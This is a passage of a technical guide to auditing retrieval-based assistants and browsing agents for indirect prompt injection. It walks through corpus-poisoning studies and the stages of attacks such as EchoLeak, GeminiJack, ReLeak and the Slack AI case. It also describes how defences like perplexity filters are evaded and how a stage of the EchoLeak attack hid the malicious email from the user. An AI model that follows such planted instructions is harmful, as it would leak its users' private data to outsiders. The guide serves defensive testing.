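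An attacker has to prepare a prefix for a particular query and embedding model, and a wrong guess about the model can make the attack fail. On FiQA, prefixes built with a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the target system used OpenAI's embeddings. Prefixes built with OpenAI's model transferred best, averaging 74% across the models tested. Keeping its embedding model secret gives a company some protection, but so few models are popular that an attacker could prepare a text for each.

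An attacker can get planted text retrieved without knowing the full query. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the query an attacker needs to know, using 623 queries on two scientific collections and planting five documents at a time. For 162 long queries, documents containing just two words picked at random from the query, about a fifth of its meaningful vocabulary, reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. Four words raised this to 89.5%. The search combined keywords with a simple form of embedding.

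An attacker can also target a topic instead of a single query. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), ten crafted passages about a chosen topic reached the top ten for most queries on that topic, including queries the attacker had not seen, under most of the embedding models tested. Staff at any company repeatedly ask the same questions about expenses, leave and passwords, so an outsider could probably write a decent list of them in an afternoon.

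### Defences in the search software

Chang and colleagues tried three defences. One rewords the query before searching, to try to stop it matching the planted text. On most collections this lowered the attack's retrieval rate by less than 10%, although on TREC-COVID the rate fell to about 44%. The rate recovered when the attack's prefix was built to suit several wordings at once.

Another defence removes text with high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns it a low probability, as it does with garbled writing. On FiQA the planted texts averaged 154.1 and genuine ones 46.6, so a filter could have told them apart. After a simple edit that kept the attack working, the planted texts scored 14.4, which made them look more natural than the genuine ones. The last defence hides random words in each document, and it had almost no effect. Hiding exactly the words of the prefix helped,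 but a defender would have to know which words to hide.

The study did not test hybrid search, which adds an embedding score to a score for matching keywords. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested it using attacks that require the search to return two planted documents together. On a collection of security questions, 19 of 50 attacks got both documents into the top five under embedding search, and none did under hybrid search. When the attacker designed the documents to satisfy both kinds of score, between 20% and 44% of attacks succeeded. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, hybrid search returned both documents in all 25 trials, so it gave no protection at this stage. Thornton still counted those attacks as failures because the documents also turned up for innocent queries, which made them easy to notice.

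Hybrid search is worth having, mainly because an attacker's text must score well on two measures at once. It does little against an attacker who repeats the user's words, because those words also earn a high keyword score. In tests by Sung and colleagues, documents that included the full query reached the top ten hybrid search results for every query on one collection and for 91% of queries on the other.

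Filtering out documents that resemble the query too closely can also remove good answers, because they resemble the question too. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting any document that contained at least 95% of the query's vocabulary, with rarer words counting for more. This removed the planted copies. The quality of ordinary results fell slightly on one collection, from 0.465 to 0.440 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but halved on the other, from 0.267 to 0.134. A stricter rule that also caught most documents with four of the query's words left ordinary search close to useless on both. Reordering the results to make them more varied did not reduce exposure.

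Researchers have proposed many other defences at this stage, including dedicated rerankers and splitting documents into parts. According to *ProGRank* (2026), benchmarks show that attacks tailored to these defences can weaken many of them. Ranking can also account for how much the company trusts each source, which is handled through trust tiers.

### Ranking by web search engines

Web search engines rank pages by their links from other pages and the reputation of their site, as well as by similarity to the query, so a stranger's new page can match a query perfectly and still not appear in the results. This gives web search some protection that a company's file search lacks. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) reports that the retrieval software of AI search engines removes the results of traditional ranking tricks, but that text written to influence the model that composes the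 answer still works.

An attacker can avoid most of the ranking problem by writing on a page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source research agents on 176 questions across 11 topics. The agents phrased their own searches, but those searches repeatedly returned the same forum threads and videos. For each topic, the researchers chose the publicly editable page that had appeared most often and added about 13 words to it. The altered page was retrieved in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it was, the agent's report named the attacker's invented product or business 38% to 51% of the time.

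Exposure was high for questions about cancelling a broadband contract, which people discuss at length on forums, and near zero for the two topics on dietary supplements. The team later tried 460 more varied supplement questions, taken from online communities, and the altered text was retrieved for 99 of them (21.5%). Choosing three pages per topic instead of one raised exposure in the main test to between 66% and 88%.

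These percentages may be high for a single forum comment. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues added the words directly to the short excerpt shown under each search result, where a real comment might not appear. A moderator could also delete the comment before the search engine recorded it. The researchers did not measure how often either happens.

Some systems use a language model to rank the candidates, which gives sellers a reason to write for the model. *GEO-Bench* (2026) compared 15 ways of writing for the model. For every method that worked well, a second model could tell the altered text from normal text, but the altered text was still hard to filter out.

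### A test with harmless marked documents

A reviewer can measure the chance of retrieval by adding harmless documents that contain a unique code, running real queries and counting how often the code comes back.

1. Pick a kind of writer from the writer set and add the documents by the route that this writer would use. A test of outside email should send an actual email from outside, so that spam filters and access rules apply. Where possible, use a copy of the collection, so that staff don't come across the test documents.
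2. Write several kinds of document, each with a made-up reference number and no instructions. Some should be off the subject. Others should be ordinary paragraphs about it by someone who hasn't seen the queries, and a few should repeat a likely query.
3. Take the queries from the agent's own search log. The user's words are a poor substitute, because the agent may rewrite them.
4. Run each query without the marked document and then with it, using the same K, filters and reranking as the live system.
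5. Record whether the code reached the agent's context, how many of the K places marked documents took, which genuine documents they pushed out, and the score of the Kth-best genuine document.
6. Delete the documents, then search for the codes to confirm that no copies remain in indexes, caches or the agent's memory.

Results from Sung and colleagues support testing with harmless text. With a standard embedding model, documents containing only the query reached the top ten every time on both collections. Adding a hostile passage left the rate at 100% on one collection and lowered it to 98.8% on the other. With an older embedding method, however, the rate for harmless filler was 13.3 percentage points lower than for the hostile passage on one collection, so it makes sense to try more than one kind of filler and report the highest rate.

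It is also best to test marked documents one at a time. When Sung and colleagues planted documents for every query together, documents meant for one query often appeared in the results for another. On one collection, 80.5% of searches returned a document planted for that query, but 96.6% returned a document planted for any query. A real attacker might well plant many documents at once, but that calls for a separate test.

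Planting marked text on public forums would mislead real readers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by adding their text to the search results before the agent received them, and only when the search engine had returned the chosen page on its own. An operator that controls its agent's search tool can run the same test with a harmless code. The operator can also use its ordinary search log to identify which editable pages an attacker would choose, by measuring the share of queries on a topic that return each page.

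### How many queries to run

If a fraction p of n queries retrieves the marked document, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If no query retrieves it, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

| Queries | 95% range if half retrieve the document | Highest plausible rate if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 6% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 3% |
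| 300 | 44% to 56% | 1% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 0.3% |

A hundred queries are enough to show whether retrieval is rare or common. About 400 give an estimate to within five percentage points, and 300 with no retrievals would support a claim that the rate is below 1%. Fifty is too few for most decisions. Thornton's 19 successes in 50 give a rate of 38%, with a 95% range of 26% to 52%.

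These figures assume that the queries are separate questions. Running 100 queries five times each gives a more reliable result for those 100, but it is not equivalent to running 500 different queries, and neither is rewording each query five ways. Tasks that involve payments or private data need their own sample, because a low average over thousands of routine searches could hide a high rate on those tasks.

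Suppose the reviewer emails the employee a marked paragraph about Leeds hotels, then runs 400 booking searches, and 120 of them return the paragraph. The retrieval rate is 30%, with a range of about 25.5% to 34.5%. If we use that range in the earlier calculation for a fraudster who has decided to attack this company, and keep its other assumptions, the chance of harm is between 5.1 and 6.9 in 1,000 bookings. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about how often the model follows the text.

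A low retrieval rate applies only to the kind of text tested. In Chang and colleagues' study, the planted instructions never reached the top five without a suitable prefix, but reached it almost every time with one. Copying the query, the strongest of the harmless options above, reached only about 20% on ArguAna, where the optimised prefix reached 77.5%. The test therefore records the score of the Kth-best genuine document. If that score is low for a query, a determined attacker could probably get their text retrieved, even if none of the marked documents were. The company could start by writing better documents on those subjects.

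## Checking an assistant that searches company email and files

A company controls most of the systems that hold its mail, files and tickets, so it can inspect them more thoroughly than anyone can inspect the web. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack AI and Google's Gemini Enterprise answer employees' questions using such records.

An assistant that searches company email and files usually builds an index beforehand so that it can answer quickly. Programs called connectors collect emails, chat messages, shared files, calendar entries and support tickets. The search software stores an embedding of each passage with a list of the people who may read the original. When an employee asks a question, the software discards every passage that the employee may not read, ranks the rest and passes the best matches to the model. For example, if a junior employee without access to the payroll folder asks about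 salaries, the model receives nothing from that folder.

### Reading rights and writing rights

This permission check decides who may read an item. Injection depends on who may write one, and the two groups can be very different:

| Item | Who can usually read it | Who can usually write to it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's inbox | The employee | Anyone with the address |
| An employee's calendar | The employee and some colleagues | Anyone who can send an invitation |
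| Support tickets | The support team | Any customer, or anyone who finds the web form |
| A public chat channel | All staff | All staff, and sometimes guests |
| A project folder | The project team | The team and invited partners |
| The payroll file | The payroll team | The payroll team |

An inbox is one of the most private places in a company and also the easiest to write to.

When an employee asks the assistant a question, the search can return only documents that the employee may read. Anyone who can write to any of those documents can therefore get text to that employee's assistant. The software checks who may read each document but not who can write to it.

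An attacker can target a secret document s without being in R(s) by writing another document p, provided that at least one employee can read both. That employee's assistant may then put s and p into the same context, where an instruction in p can affect what the model does with s. Senior staff are more exposed because their wide reading rights give their assistants access to more secrets and to documents from more writers, any of whom could be an attacker.

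### EchoLeak, stage by stage

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak company data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the attack from the finders' report. The attacker has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot, but can send email to an employee who uses it. The attack then runs as follows:

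1. The outsider sends an email with no attachment or malware. It reads like a work request to a human colleague, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions misses it.
2. The email joins the material that Copilot can search, whether or not the employee opens it.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, such as an internal project. The search returns the email together with internal documents.
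4. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks sensitive details out of its context and writes them into a web address in its answer. A filter meant to remove outside links misses this one.
5. The employee's app loads an image from that address automatically. Microsoft had blocked images from unapproved sites, but the request goes through an approved Microsoft service, and the data reaches the attacker's server.

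In the third stage, the email must match questions that the attacker cannot see. According to a summary on techwormom.pages.dev, Aim Labs used the term "RAG spraying" for the solution, in which the attacker covers many likely questions, either in one long email that the index will split up or in several shorter ones. Chang and colleagues' experiment on the Enron archive suggests that one well-prepared email can be enough when the attacker guesses the question.

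Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, though they do have to ask Copilot something. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, so the employee would have seen only something like a broken image.

Microsoft finished fixing the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the public record, in which Microsoft describes a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The privileges required are listed as "none". That is accurate if privileges mean an account, though the attacker could write to the employee's inbox, as the company allows anyone to do.

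Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of a new option to keep outside communications out of Copilot's context in some situations. Stripping links blocks one way for data to leak, and the option means fewer outsiders can put text in Copilot's context. But if the model still reads an outside email, it may still follow instructions in it.

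### Slack, Google and Microsoft again

The gap between reading and writing rights had already caused a dispute in August 2024. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker in a company's Slack workspace who creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. When another employee asks Slack AI for a login key they stored in a private channel, the search returns both the key and the attacker's message. The answer then contains a link that sends the key to the attacker if the employee clicks it.

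Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient. It replied that all members can search public channels, including ones they haven't joined, and that this was "intended behavior". Slack was right about who could read public channels, but PromptArmor's complaint was that someone with no right to read the private channel could influence what the assistant did with its contents. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

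The writer in that demonstration was an insider. In a case at Google the following year, an outsider could have carried out the attack, as in EchoLeak. Noma Security found a flaw in Gemini Enterprise in June 2025, named it GeminiJack and reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The attacker could place the text in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, and an ordinary search would trigger the attack. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives the example of an employee asking to see the company's budgets. Google fixed the flaw. Its agent platform for Gemini Enterprise now also checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and a set of plain-language rules before the call runs, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's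 Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

On 3 December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel. Like EchoLeak, they begin with an unread email that Copilot retrieves for an ordinary work question, but they send the data out by new routes. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes these routes as an image that Microsoft's Bing service fetched, a link inside an Office or PDF file that Copilot had created, and code that Copilot ran in a supposedly isolated environment. Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November.

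| Case | Writer | Route in | What the user had to do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Any workspace member | A post in a public channel | Ask a question, then click a link | Called the search behaviour intended, then announced a patch |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anyone who could email the employee | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Server-side fix, with no action needed from customers |
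| GeminiJack, 2025 | Anyone who could send or share an item | Email, invitation or shared document | Run an ordinary search | Fixed the flaw |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Anyone who could email the employee | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Three server-side fixes in about two months |

Commenting on EchoLeak, Willison (2025) warned that any system is at risk when it combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Microsoft closed the routes EchoLeak used to send data out, but Copilot kept gaining abilities, and each new one could open another route. A company that relies on the vendor's patches should therefore expect to repeat its own checks whenever the assistant gains a new ability.

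In another demonstration, researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, and Google's Gemini read them when the user asked about the day's events, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*. Google says it has fixed that too. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that opened a two-way channel into a Copilot chat once the user asked about the document. The attacker could then send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next, whereas the attackers in the earlier cases had to write all their instructions in advance, without knowing what the assistant would find.

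### Demonstrations and known attacks

Researchers staged all of these attacks, and most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product, but the people who did this also reported it. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Cato knows of no real attack that used the ReLeak routes.

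This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attack. An employee probably wouldn't have. In PromptArmor's main test, Slack AI's answer cited the private channel but not the attacker's message, although the answer in a second test did cite the message. Vendors are more likely to notice, because they run the servers and can search their logs for a pattern once they know what it looks like. Their statements therefore deserve some weight, at least about the exact routes they have patched, but are weak evidence about routes that nobody has reported yet.

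### A contest with 461,640 attempts

Single demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how hard it was to build or which defence would have stopped it. Microsoft and several partners ran a public contest to find out, and *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Participants wrote emails to a simulated mail assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not requested. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant's context, get past the defence and trigger the sending tool with the right address and content.

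There were four levels. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, and the attacker's email was always among them. In the other two, the user asked about a topic and the software retrieved the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker had to get through the search as well. The fourth level also required the attacker to steal a profit forecast from another email. The organisers combined these levels with two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini) and five defences:

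- a text classifier, which looks for injections in the wording of an email
- spotlighting, which marks the outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it
- TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect a change of task
- an LLM judge, a language model prompted to flag injections
- all of these together

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. About 362,000 reached the model's context. Of those, some 180,000 escaped detection, 7,200 triggered the tool and 3,000 met every condition for success, which is less than 1% of all submissions. Emails that escaped detection were less likely to trigger the tool, which fired for only 4% of them, compared with about 19% of the emails that the defences caught.

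Counting submissions makes the attackers look weaker than they were, since most teams failed many times before finding something that worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the teams that attempted a task eventually solved it:

| Defence | Teams that succeeded (level four, GPT-4o-mini) | Average attempts before a team's first success (all levels) | Working phase 1 attacks detected afterwards |
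|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60–68% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76–95% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | – | 99.8% (detectors only) |

The classifier did worst, probably because ordinary work email is full of instructions. Many of the successful attacks looked like a message from a colleague asking for a favour. The LLM judge did best of the single defences, but it costs more to run, and teams varied very widely around the average of 506 attempts. Combining the defences helped most, though one team in six still got past them.

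In the second phase, from March to April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. None of the 90,916 submissions beat the full combination of defences on GPT-4o-mini. However, that phase used only the two levels without a topic search. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so a company can't tell from the result which change to copy.

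Attackers in the contest received feedback on every submission and faced no penalty for failing, whereas hundreds of strange emails to a real employee would attract attention. But a real attacker could buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on a private mailbox. Defence was also easier in the contest than it would be at work. The organisers set the classifiers to raise false alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. At a company that receives 10,000 emails a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 500 false alarms daily.

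After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on other models, counting any unauthorised use of the tool as a success. The success rate was 58% against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and about 23% against GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. On the standard agent benchmarks, the rate for GPT-5 had been at most 0.2%, so a vendor's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks sent by email. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked. Ninety succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. The trend is encouraging, and labs have released stronger models since, but nobody had refined those 500 attacks against their targets, as the human teams had done with theirs.

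### Can a company trust its own documents?

People often argue that the danger comes from outside mail and that the assistant can safely rely on internal documents. This is partly true, because staff have to log in, the system records their edits, and an employee who plants an instruction risks being sacked. It is close to true for a document like the payroll policy, which only three named people can change.

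It fails first because employees copy outside text into company systems. A recruiter saves a CV to the hiring folder, or a support agent pastes a customer's message into an internal bug report. When Slack AI began to search uploaded files in August 2024, PromptArmor warned that an employee might download a PDF with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack, so the attacker would not need an account. PromptArmor had not tested this but considered it highly likely to work. Once an outside file is on the shared drive, the index may list the employee who saved it as its author.

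The assistant can also do the copying. If it summarises an outside email and saves the summary as a Word document, an instruction from the email could survive in a file that looks entirely internal. The ReLeak file route shows that Copilot could save a document shaped by an outsider's email, although the researchers used it to extract data, not to plant text for later.

Internal accounts also vary widely. In the hotel example, 460 people could save files to the shared drive, and 60 of them worked for other firms. An attacker who steals any one of their passwords can save files there too. In the Slack demonstration, an ordinary member with no special rights could carry out the attack while alone in the channel. So a company can reasonably trust a particular document if it knows who can edit it and where its text came from. The document's location on a company server doesn't establish either.

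### The checks, in order

**Routes by which outsiders can write.** The check starts by listing, for each connector that is switched on, the ways a person without an account could get text into it. Email, invitations and ticket forms are obvious routes. Shared mailboxes, guest accounts in chat and folders shared with partners are easier to overlook, and so are meeting transcripts, because anything an outside participant says on a call may end up in the index. Trying each route from an outside account confirms whether it works, which can depend on settings. Some calendars show an invitation before anyone accepts it, and the assistant may or may not search the spam folder. If a connector lets in text from many outsiders and provides few useful answers, the company can consider switching it off.

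**The reviewer should find out whether the system can separate outside content from inside content.** This means looking at both the index and what the model receives, since a banner that warns the human reader about an external email may never reach the model. The reviewer should then follow one outside attachment as an employee saves it to the shared drive, copies a paragraph into a new document and asks the assistant for a summary. The reviewer should note the step at which the record of its outside origin disappears, because labels for outside content are useful only up to that point.

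The check should include files that many people can edit, which an export of sharing permissions will usually identify. A hostile email reaches one employee's assistant, but a hostile edit to a wiki page that all 400 staff can read could reach 400 assistants. The most urgent files have many editors and many readers, and cover subjects on which people act without checking, such as supplier bank details, password resets or expense rules. Restricting editing to a few owners causes little disruption, because most staff only read these pages. The check should also include old public channels and folders that anyone with the link can edit.

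The retrieval test with unique codes also works here, using harmless marked items and a few additions. The tester sends one marked item to a test employee through each outside route and records how long each item takes to become searchable. After running the test from that employee's account, the tester repeats the questions from a second account that should not be able to read the items. If a code appears there, the read permissions are also broken, which is a separate and more familiar fault. The tester also checks whether the answer cites the marked item whenever the model has received it, because an employee who can see an unknown sender among the sources has some chance of noticing an attack.

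The reviewer doesn't need to plant any instructions to test how data could leave the company. From the test account, the reviewer can openly ask the assistant for an answer that includes an image or a link hosted on a server the company owns, then check that server's log for requests that nobody clicked to send. The reviewer can repeat the test with a saved document and, if the assistant can run code, with a short program that tries to contact the server. Any such request reveals a route for data to leave, which the company should close or report to the vendor before connecting the assistant to real mail.

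## Checking an agent that browses and searches the web

A company can restrict who edits its wiki, but it can't control who edits a hotel's website or what guests write in reviews. To check a browsing agent, a reviewer has to find out which strangers' text reaches the model and what the agent could then do with the user's accounts.

### The writers of a single page

Suppose the hotel assistant opens a booking site's page for a hotel in Leeds. The address bar shows only the booking site's name. The site's operator wrote the headings and the booking form, but the hotel wrote the description. Guests wrote the reviews, and other travellers commented underneath. An advertiser supplied the banner, which loads from another site in an embedded frame. Outside companies may also supply the map and the chat box.

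Websites defend against hostile comments by disabling any program code in what users post, so that a browser displays the code as text instead of running it. This doesn't stop an injection, which is ordinary prose. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, gives an example from Instagram. The researchers sent a user a direct message containing instructions. When the user asked the browser's agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them to the researchers. The attack required no access to Instagram beyond the ability to send a message.

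### From query to link

Different writers can influence a web task at each stage:

| Stage | What the agent works from | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Its own search terms | The user at first, then also the writers of pages it has already read |
| Results | Titles, short excerpts and adverts | Publishers, commenters whose words appear in an excerpt, advertisers, and whoever runs the search service |
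| Page | Main text, frames and sometimes hidden text | The operator, sellers, reviewers, commenters, advertisers and outside suppliers |
| Link | The next page | Whoever placed the link, then everyone who can write to the page it leads to |

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades attackers by what they can write. Some can only publish their own pages, others can add to popular pages that belong to someone else, and a third group can put entries directly into the search results, for example by buying adverts. The paper reviews 34 studies of attacks on searching agents and related systems. Only nine dealt with the planning stage, where text the agent has read changes what it looks for next. None considered an attacker who controls the search service or the software that fetches pages, so a reviewer has little evidence about that risk.

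### What the same-origin policy protects

Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which prevents code on a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. An origin is the scheme (such as https), host (the named server) and port (a number that identifies a service on the server) that content comes from. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and a hostile site in another, the hostile site cannot read the bank balance or the cookies that keep the user logged in. The policy also separates a page from a frame it loads from another origin.

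The policy doesn't restrict the user, who can read a bank balance and type it into a forum. A browser agent often has the same freedom. It may read a page, the advert inside it and a second tab into one context. The browser still stops the advert's code from reading the surrounding page, but the advert's text may persuade the agent to read the page and pass on what it finds.

Reviews and comments usually come from the same origin as the rest of the page, so the same-origin policy did not separate a guest's review from the booking site's own text even before agents existed.

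### Seven browser agents

In April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, reported the results of testing seven browser agents in late January and early February. They built pages on two domains and put a different fact about a fictional Alice in each. One page stated that she liked cats and contained a frame from the other domain stating that she liked horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked about the page, it had read the frame. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, in which it can act on pages:

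| Browser agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads a masked password | Types into a page for the user | Typed what the page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
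| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Every agent could see pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the user turned on that setting. The last column comes from an easy test, in which the user asked the agent to take any action the page specified. A "no" there is weak evidence that the agent would resist a carefully written injection.

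The researchers demonstrated a full attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user asked for a summary of a page, and text on the page led the agent to include the contents of a frame from another origin. The agent then entered the summary into a form that sent it to the researchers' server. The attack also worked in reverse, with a frame taking content from the page around it. That version is probably more dangerous, because sites that hold private data often refuse to load inside someone else's page, while many pages carry adverts in frames.

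Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack because they read frames from other origins and could type into pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no injection that worked on these three, but they didn't try to write sophisticated ones. In these browsers, the separation between sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. An attacker who overcame it could also have the agent take actions on another site, such as submitting a form. Claude for Chrome could do the most damage this way because it can run its own code inside any page or frame.

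The researchers reported their findings to all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete injection attack. The Atlas demonstration did use a simplified injection, but the study was about what an attacker gains once an injection succeeds, which OpenAI did not address. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out.

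These products change quickly, so the table is a better guide to what to test than to how any current version behaves. Chrome's agent gained the ability to type into pages during the study. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes read frames in early trials but never in the final ones, which suggests that the limit came from the model's behavior rather than a restriction in the software. Google had also described limits on which origins Chrome's agent may use for a task. A reviewer can repeat the tests because the researchers have published their pages and prompts. Their paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In the accompanying summary, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution and single out Claude for Chrome as a particular concern.

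### Trust zones and site isolation

Trail of Bits describes the same weakness in terms of four trust zones: the chat, the model provider's servers, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. The agent's tools move data between these zones, and four kinds of movement can do harm:

| Movement | Example |
|---|---|
| Internet to chat | A web page or PDF adds instructions |
| User's websites to chat | The agent reads a page on which the user is logged in |
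| Chat to user's websites | The agent logs the user into an account that the attacker controls |
| Chat to internet | The agent opens an address that contains private data |

The first movement alone is enough to plant a false fact in an answer. To steal data from another site, an attacker needs the first, second and fourth together, which the researchers achieved on real products. They don't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so readers can't tell whether they include any of the seven browsers. The account also covers a case that the same-origin policy misses, because the Instagram message and the private messages it exposed came from the same site.

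The company mainly proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The program would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. The agent could send requests anywhere while the list was empty, only to the listed origin if there was one, and nowhere if there were two or more. This would block most theft between sites, but a literal version would also stop the hotel assistant from opening a second hotel's website after reading the first. Comparing hotels would require a separate chat for each one and a safe way to combine the results. The agent could also still send data to the one origin on its list, where other users of that site might be able to read it.

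Modern browsers run each website in its own process, so a site that takes over its process still cannot reach the others. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, presented at a 2026 security conference, examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions. In all of them except WebPilot, which could only read and summarise pages, a hostile page that had taken over its own process could send the agent a forged internal message that looked like a request from the user. All nine exposed stored information such as chat histories, email addresses or the keys they use to access a model.

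Unlike ordinary injection, this attack needs a flaw in the browser itself. Lee and colleagues used known flaws in an old version of Chromium, the software underlying many browsers. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers disclosed an average of at least one such flaw every two months, each of which would let a page take over its process. The attacker would then need a second flaw to reach other sites in an ordinary browser, but not in an agentic one. Fast updates therefore matter more for agentic browsers, yet Trail of Bits found many agentic browsers weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches.

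A redesign can also introduce a new weakness. After Lee and colleagues sent their report to the makers of BrowserOS, the makers changed how it delivers the user's requests to the agent. The researchers found that a web page could still forge a request under the new design, and no longer needed a browser flaw to do it.

The same study tested ordinary injections that only tried to make the agent open a chosen address. These succeeded in 89% of attempts on BrowserOS and 52% on Nanobrowser, an extension. Injections that required several steps failed. Reviewers can't assume these would also fail on stronger models, since an agent that is better at long tasks may also be better at following an attacker's multi-step instructions.

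### Sellers who control only their own listing

A seller on a marketplace has a reason to influence agents and, in most cases, no interest in stealing data. Wang and colleagues, whose October 2026 study showed that a seller could steer an agent through the product's own material, used 24 kinds of decision, from travel to software. They combined each with two user profiles and three levels of product quality, which gave 144 tasks per condition. A GPT-5 agent worked on them in three environments, and six language models took turns playing the user. The table shows how often these simulated users authorised the seller's product, averaged over the six:

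| Environment | How the agent works | Neutral listing | Listing with added directions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | Helps inside the user's apps and reads local notes | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | Decides first whether to offer help | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | Draws on remembered details about the user | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

(Rounding explains why two of the gains differ slightly from the columns beside them.)

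No real person made any of these choices. People may distrust an unfamiliar brand, look elsewhere or put off the decision, so the gains are a poor estimate of what a seller could achieve with real buyers. The agent's behaviour is stronger evidence because it depends less on who plays the user. In PARE, the agent recommended the seller's product in 42.9% of tasks with the neutral listing and in 99.8% with the added directions. In the other two environments, the recommendation rate roughly doubled.

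Personalisation accounted for a large part of the effect in PARE but not in ProPerSim. In PARE, with GPT-5 as both agent and user, directions to focus on the product raised authorisations from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding a direction to connect the product with the user's needs raised them to 79.9%, and adding an offer of further help raised them to 88.2%. Offering help without the personal connection led to fewer authorisations (34.0%) than the focus alone. In ProPerSim, with the same models, the agent already received details about the user, and the direction to personalise added only 4.9 percentage points to the focus alone.

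Every product in the study met the user's firm requirements, but simulated users still authorised the weaker, more expensive ones less often. When the researchers replayed proposals with details that did not fit the user's needs, the simulated user rejected all of them. A seller using this method could therefore win business from comparable or somewhat better rivals, but the study provides no evidence that the seller could sell something plainly unsuitable.

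The added directions went well beyond praising the product. Some were disguised as instructions from the platform to propose that product. A marketplace that screened its listings might catch such text, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it would get past a filter.

### Agents that research unattended

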